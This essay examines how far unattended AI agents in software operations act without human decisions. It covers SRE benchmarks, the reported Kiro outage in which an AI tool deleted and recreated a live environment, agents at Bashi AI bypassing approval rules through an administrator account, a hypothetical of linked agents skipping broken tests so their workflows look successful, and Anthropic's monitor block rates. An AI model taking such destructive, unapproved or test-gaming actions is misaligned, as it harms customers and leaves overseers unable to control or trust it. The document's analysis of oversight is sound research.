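The live benchmarks of 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, mostly put a single fault into an otherwise healthy system. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built a harder test with 90 problems, including hardware faults, several faults at once and harmless disturbances that can mislead the agent. They tested Stratus, an agent built for operations, and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with several models.

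The agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the problems, depending on the agent and model, and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. They did well on faults in the applications but much worse on some other kinds of fault. When several things had failed, they tended to find only part of the cause.

An agent can pass the repair test without passing the diagnosis test. The repair passes if the system is healthy again and the target fault is gone. For the diagnosis, a language model answers nine yes-or-no questions about the agent's explanation. An expert agreed with the model's verdict on 95 of 100 diagnoses, so this scoring seems reliable. The agents tested ran on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have since been succeeded, so current agents may do better.

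In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that agents were much less successful when faults kept arriving. They injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, then watched for another 30 minutes. The agent started every two minutes and had to diagnose the faults from a stream of alerts. On average, about six faults were active at once, and between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, fitted more than one active fault.

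For each fault, the agent earned a third of a point for connecting it to the right alerts, a third for locating its cause and a third for repairing it. Each step counted only if the agent had completed the earlier ones, and attempting a forbidden operation halved the score for the whole run. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, which an agent could reach by connecting 80% of faults to their alerts, locating the cause of 44% and repairing none.

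That invented breakdown may be close to reality, because Tian and colleagues report that agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was active. But each fault disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes, so an agent fixing faulty code had only that long to write the change, build the software and deploy it. They also deliberately made the schedule more stressful than a typical hour in production. Their result therefore applies more to nights when many things fail together than to a single memory alert.

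### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, failed in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused it. Unnamed Amazon employees told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. They also described at least one other disruption involving Amazon's AI tools.

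Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected no other service and no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more often. It said the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

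These accounts are mostly compatible. The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible, and the employees say that Kiro chose to do it. Amazon is right that any tool can misuse excessive permissions, but this doesn't explain why Kiro would choose such a drastic repair when an engineer with the same access might have tried a smaller one.

It is less clear whether anyone was supervising. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but had its operator's permissions. An engineer was responsible for the run, but we can't count the outage as a failure of an unattended run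 because these accounts don't establish whether that person was watching or approved the deletion. The outage shows a weakness also present at Bashi AI, where agents working through an administrator's account could get around the approval rules.

### Whether to wait for a person at night

An approval request at night has a cost, because the fault continues while someone wakes up. Suppose the web shop's checkout starts failing at 4am, under these assumptions:

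- The fault costs the shop $200 an hour.
- The agent immediately proposes a repair, which is right 80% of the time.
- An engineer needs 30 minutes to wake up and judge the proposal, and always judges it correctly.
- If the proposal is wrong, she needs the same total time to fix the fault whether or not the agent has already tried its own repair.

Waiting for the engineer costs $100 per incident. If the agent acts at once, the shop saves that $100 in 80% of incidents, or $80 per incident on average. In the other 20%, it saves nothing and pays for any extra damage from the wrong repair. Automatic repair is therefore cheaper if a wrong repair does less than $80 / 0.2 = $400 of extra damage on average.

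If a needless restart costs the shop $10 in lost orders, automatic restarts save an average of $78 per incident compared with waiting. If a wrong deletion costs $20,000, automatic deletions cost an average of $3,920 more per incident than waiting, and they would cost about $101 more even if the agent were right 99% of the time.

The $400 limit depends on when an engineer is available and how many wrong proposals she catches. If nobody is on call until nine, waiting costs $1,000, and automatic repair is cheaper unless a wrong repair does more than $4,000 of damage. If the engineer wakes at four but approves half of the wrong proposals, the limit is $800, because asking her prevents only half the damage. That error rate may be more realistic than perfect judgment, given how few testers refused the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

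The dollar figures are invented. The 80% is close to the best repair rate in SREGym, but an agent that fails to repair a fault doesn't always make things worse, so the real risk may be lower. On these figures, the shop should let the agent restart the invoice service on its own, wake an engineer before any change that could lose data, and leave the memory bug fix as a pull request for the morning.

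## How far unattended running extends a system's autonomy

The web shop's rules determine whether its agent restarts a service on its own or waits for an engineer, because the same model could do either.

A system's effective autonomy is how much it does between human decisions, and with what effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, depending on the model, the user's oversight and the product's design. A team can therefore make an agent much more autonomous without changing the model, by moving it from a developer's terminal to a nightly schedule.

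### What a model can do alone

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of how much a model can do without help. Its "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. It also notes that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. The invoice bug fits that description better than a request to make the checkout less confusing, which doesn't fit it.

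A time horizon also doesn't limit how long a scheduled job can continue. A model with a one-hour horizon would probably fail at a week-long project, but it can be scheduled to fix a half-hour bug every night for a year.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and compared this with METR's estimates. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them.

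The two figures are weak evidence for this, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR measures human working time and Anthropic measures the agent's running time. If an agent needed 30 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, then at the same rate a 42-minute turn would cover work that takes a person seven hours, and some users would already be giving the agent tasks beyond its horizon.

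Anthropic has better evidence that the set-up matters. From October 2025 to January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were also changing how they worked. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users joined. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

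### Three measures of effective autonomy

Companies use the word "autonomous" loosely. Khelifi and colleagues quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in April 2026 that the company's engineers were orchestrating "fully autonomous digital task forces". Anthropic says none of the AI research it has measured is fully autonomous, but the two companies might be describing quite similar arrangements.

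Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for the automation of AI research, such as the capital share of research spending. They also want to know whether human oversight can keep pace. A team with one nightly agent needs something simpler, which it can calculate from its own logs. The following three measures are a proposal made here, not an industry standard:

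- **Actions per human decision.** Divide the agent's tool calls by the number of decisions people make about its actions, its set-up or its finished work.
- **Consequential actions before any decision.** Take the actions that affect customers, colleagues or outside systems, including any release of the agent's code. Then find the share that take effect before a person has decided on the action itself or on the work it belongs to. The original set-up doesn't count here, because it comes before every action.
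- **Delay until someone looks.** Measure the time between an action and the moment a person sees it or its result.

Suppose the web shop's 2am agent makes 60 tool calls a run, or 21,900 a year. A developer set it up once, and people reviewed the 300 pull requests it opened. On the other 65 nights it found nothing it could fix. The setup and reviews add up to 301 human decisions, or about 73 actions per decision. An interactive session with 60 actions and 15 approval prompts has 4 actions per decision, so putting the model on a schedule raised the figure about 18-fold.

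Suppose also that the agent posts a comment to the affected customer each time it opens a pull request, and that every merge releases the fix. If the reviewers merge all 300 pull requests, the job produces 600 consequential actions a year. The releases wait for a reviewer's decision, but the comments, which are half of the total, go out before anyone has looked at them.

The developer looks at nine, seven hours after a weekday run starts. If nobody works at weekends, Saturday's run waits 55 hours.

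### What changes when merges become automatic

The shop might let software merge 200 of the simpler fixes, or all 300, without a person involved. The agent does the same work in either case.

| Set-up | Actions per human decision | Consequential actions before any decision | Delay until someone looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive session, 15 prompts | 4 | None, if the prompts cover them | Seconds or minutes |
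| Nightly job, people review all 300 fixes | 73 | 50% | 7 to 55 hours |
| Nightly job, software merges 200 | 217 | 83% | No limit for the 200 |
| Nightly job, software merges all 300 | 21,900 | 100% | No limit |

When software merges every change, people decide only how the system is first set up. A change can then run indefinitely before anyone looks at it, because nobody has to check a fix that seems to work. If Saturday's fix leaves the tax off invoices and the shop handles 100 orders an hour, 5,500 customers could get a wrong invoice by nine on Monday, even if the developer notices the problem immediately that morning. If a person had to approve the fix, the weekend would only have delayed its release.

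Pull requests still have some use after merges become automatic. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) distinguishes five roles of pull requests, including combining changes, letting people review them, and recording who proposed and approved them. Automatic merging keeps the tested changes together but removes human review, and the record may contain no human approval.

These measures describe autonomy, not risk. An agent that can only add labels may be harmless at 21,900 actions per decision, while an agent with access to the customer database could do serious damage at 4. A good AI reviewer could make the automatic merges safer without changing the number of human decisions.

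The measures also don't show how carefully people decide. If reviewers approved half of the 300 fixes without reading them, a team that excluded those approvals would count 151 decisions, with about 145 actions per decision. An interactive user who accepts all 15 prompts out of habit may have made no real decisions after starting the session.

### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's data suggests that people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of this increase may come from people learning how to change the settings.

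Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, although experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. In either case, nobody is watching an unattended run to interrupt it.

The agent's own questions disappear too. Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped work in 500,000 interactive turns:

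| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice of approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent running unattended can't get answers from the user. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Running unattended therefore removes the most human input from the most complex tasks, even if some of the questions were unnecessary.

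Anthropic also analyzed almost a million individual tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. It estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement was less common in calls for complex tasks (67%) than in calls for minimal ones (87%).

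If 0.8% of the agent's actions in the web shop's nightly job were irreversible, it would take about 175 irreversible actions a year, or roughly one every two days. The true number depends on the agent's tools, and could be zero if the agent can't send email or delete data.

None of this directly measures unattended runs. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code come only from interactive sessions, as do those in its later report on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. The API data probably includes many unattended agents, but Anthropic can't reliably connect separate calls into one run, so it can't calculate actions per human decision for those agents.

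### Who starts and who merges

Public pull requests offer some evidence about human decisions to start a run and accept its output. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) classified 29,585 completed pull requests from the AIDev dataset by who initiated and who approved them. It treated the account that made the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged the pull request as the approver.

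Agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people initiated at least 95.6% of those from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People did almost all the merging, and automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of all merges.

Agents may not have made the decision to merge even in those 54 cases. In 33 of them, a person had reviewed the change before a bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a team may have set the software to merge any change that passed its tests. Because the logs record who carried out a merge but not who decided on it, Chung and Hassan treat the 21 cases, 0.07% of the sample, as an upper limit on how often agents had the authority to merge by themselves.

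This limit is too low if agents use people's accounts, as they did at Bashi AI, where Chung and Hassan's method would have counted the agents' merges as human. The same problem makes it harder to tell who started the work. Codex is in the group where people supposedly led the work, even though from its launch it worked through tasks that users couldn't redirect. The difference between the groups may partly reflect whose account each product uses.

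A human merge can also involve very little scrutiny. About three-quarters of the Codex pull requests were merged with no recorded review, while 90% of Copilot's entered review. Differences between projects probably explain some of this gap, because part of it reversed in 34 repositories that used both kinds of product. The data also comes almost entirely from mid-2025, before GitHub and Anthropic offered approvals by software. It is good evidence that people still controlled most merges then, but not that they do now.

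### 30,000 agents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people and software oversee the agents. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised.

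Supervision could range from reading every result to glancing at a summary, so we can't tell from the 26% how many actions Claude took per human decision. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

The next level on the scale is full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as an AI system finding a problem, working out what to do, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it without human involvement. Anthropic says it hasn't reached this level in any of the research it measured. The web shop's nightly job would come close once merges were automatic, because the agent would pick a bug, fix it, test the fix and release it. The job would be far easier than AI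 research, but it would also need fewer human decisions.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Most of these get only further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

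At that rate, roughly 220 cases reached a person in August, or about one for every 4.5 million agent decisions. Engineers also gave the agents tasks and reviewed some of their work, so the agents certainly took far fewer than 4.5 million actions per human decision. But the figures show that people do very little of the monitoring themselves. The number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

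Outsiders have had difficulty checking what AI contributes to Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

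### Whether linked runs pursue a goal

It may seem wrong to count a year of nightly runs as one autonomous system when each run may last only 20 minutes before its machine is deleted. K. Eric Drexler made a general form of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from services that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources, without building a single agent with long-term goals of its own. A collection of these services working together wouldn't automatically become such an agent, in his view.

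Unattended runs fit this description in several ways. A person chooses the task and the schedule, and software enforces the time limit. The model has no information about the previous run unless someone gives it a record. If the developer deletes the schedule, nothing in the job's normal operation would start it again.

A goal can persist outside the model. Suppose an agent fails to fix an invoicing error on Monday but notes in a memory file that the mistake is probably in the tax calculation. Tuesday's run continues from that note, and by Friday five short runs have done the work of one long one. An open issue can have the same effect. If agents can also edit their own instructions, later runs may work differently because of what earlier ones found.

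Both views can be tested against the three linked workflows in dotnet/runtime, where agents report failed tests, attempt repairs and propose better instructions. Each run is bounded, as Drexler's argument suggests, but the work doesn't end with the run, because the issue stays open and a later run can pick it up. Khelifi and colleagues also describe a tracker issue that preserves the third agent's measurement period from one run to the next. Existing issues and pull requests help the agents avoid repeating work. The workflows therefore keep working towards the same result for several weeks and adjust after failures, even though no single run lasts that long.

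People still control the goal, because they review each change to the instructions. If those changes merged automatically, the goal could gradually change. For example, the third agent might notice that reviewers often reject repairs to slow tests, so it might tell the second agent to skip those tests. A later edit might stop the first agent from reporting them. The number of open issues would fall and the workflows would appear to succeed, while more tests stayed broken.

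Drexler's description is therefore right about the individual run. The goals of these workflows are in schedules, issues and text files that people can read and delete, which is much easier than finding a goal inside a model. But to measure autonomy, a team should add up the actions and decisions of all the workflows that pass work to one another, instead of measuring each run separately.

Suppose the web shop copies the .NET arrangement. One agent looks for faults twice a day, using 30 actions each time, the repair agent uses 60 actions a night, and a third agent uses 20 a day to review the results. Together they take 140 actions a day, or 51,100 a year. People make 327 decisions over the year: three during set-up, 300 when reviewing fixes, and 24 when reviewing changes to the instructions. That is about 156 actions per human decision, compared with 73 for the repair agent alone.

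If the shop stopped reviewing instruction changes, the figure would rise only to about 169. Yet ending that review may be the most important change, since each new instruction can affect hundreds of later runs. The share of consequential actions taken before any decision would be a better measure of it, if the team counts instruction changes as consequential.

### How small conveniences add up

Few teams would choose 21,900 actions per human decision at the start. They are more likely to reach it through a series of reasonable changes. The web shop might make them like this:

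1. In January, a developer schedules the agent for 2am. Nobody approves single actions any more, but people review every pull request.
2. In March, an administrator lets CI run on the agent's work without a click, because the developer is tired of arriving to untested fixes. This seems safe because someone still reviews the code before the merge.
3. In June, the team lets Copilot approve changes to the help pages, where a mistake does little harm.
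4. In September, Copilot's approvals have gone well, so the team extends them to the invoice code and merges whatever passes the tests. This seems safe because CI checks every change.
5. Every merge has deployed automatically since before the agent arrived, so nobody thinks about it.

In January, the developer kept human review of every pull request. The administrator relied on that review in March, and the team removed it in September because the tests were passing. The tests and Copilot were then the only checks before a release, which nobody had agreed to in advance.

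Later waivers matter more than earlier ones. Suppose the agent produces 16 bad changes a year and the shop has four independent checks, each of which catches half of the bad changes that reach it. On average, one bad change a year gets through all four. If the shop waives the checks one at a time, that number rises to 2, then 4, then 8, and finally 16, so the first waiver adds one bad change a year and the last adds eight.

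In practice, checks aren't independent. If two AI reviewers overlook the same bugs, removing one may let through almost no additional bugs. The team may then conclude that the other reviewer is unnecessary too, which makes the problem harder to notice.

Responsibility for these settings is also divided, and nobody has to approve the combined result. A developer writes the schedule, a repository administrator changes the CI setting, and an organization's administrator may control automatic approvals. A vendor can change a default, as Microsoft did when it made Autonomous mode the default for new incident plans.

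There isn't yet good evidence of how often teams end up in this position. The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users shows individuals relaxing one control, and Bashi AI shows what can happen when a small company relaxes several. Neither shows how a typical team's settings change over time. Some waivers make sense because a better check has replaced the old one. For example, if a classifier catches more dangerous commands than a tired person does, bringing back the permission prompts would add human decisions but probably make the system less safe.

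A team can still make someone responsible for the total. One person could be in charge of the three measures for each linked set of workflows and recalculate them whenever a setting changes. The team could also set limits in advance, such as requiring someone to look at every release within a day. Under that limit, the September change would have needed either a developer on weekend duty or a deliberate decision to accept 55 hours without one.
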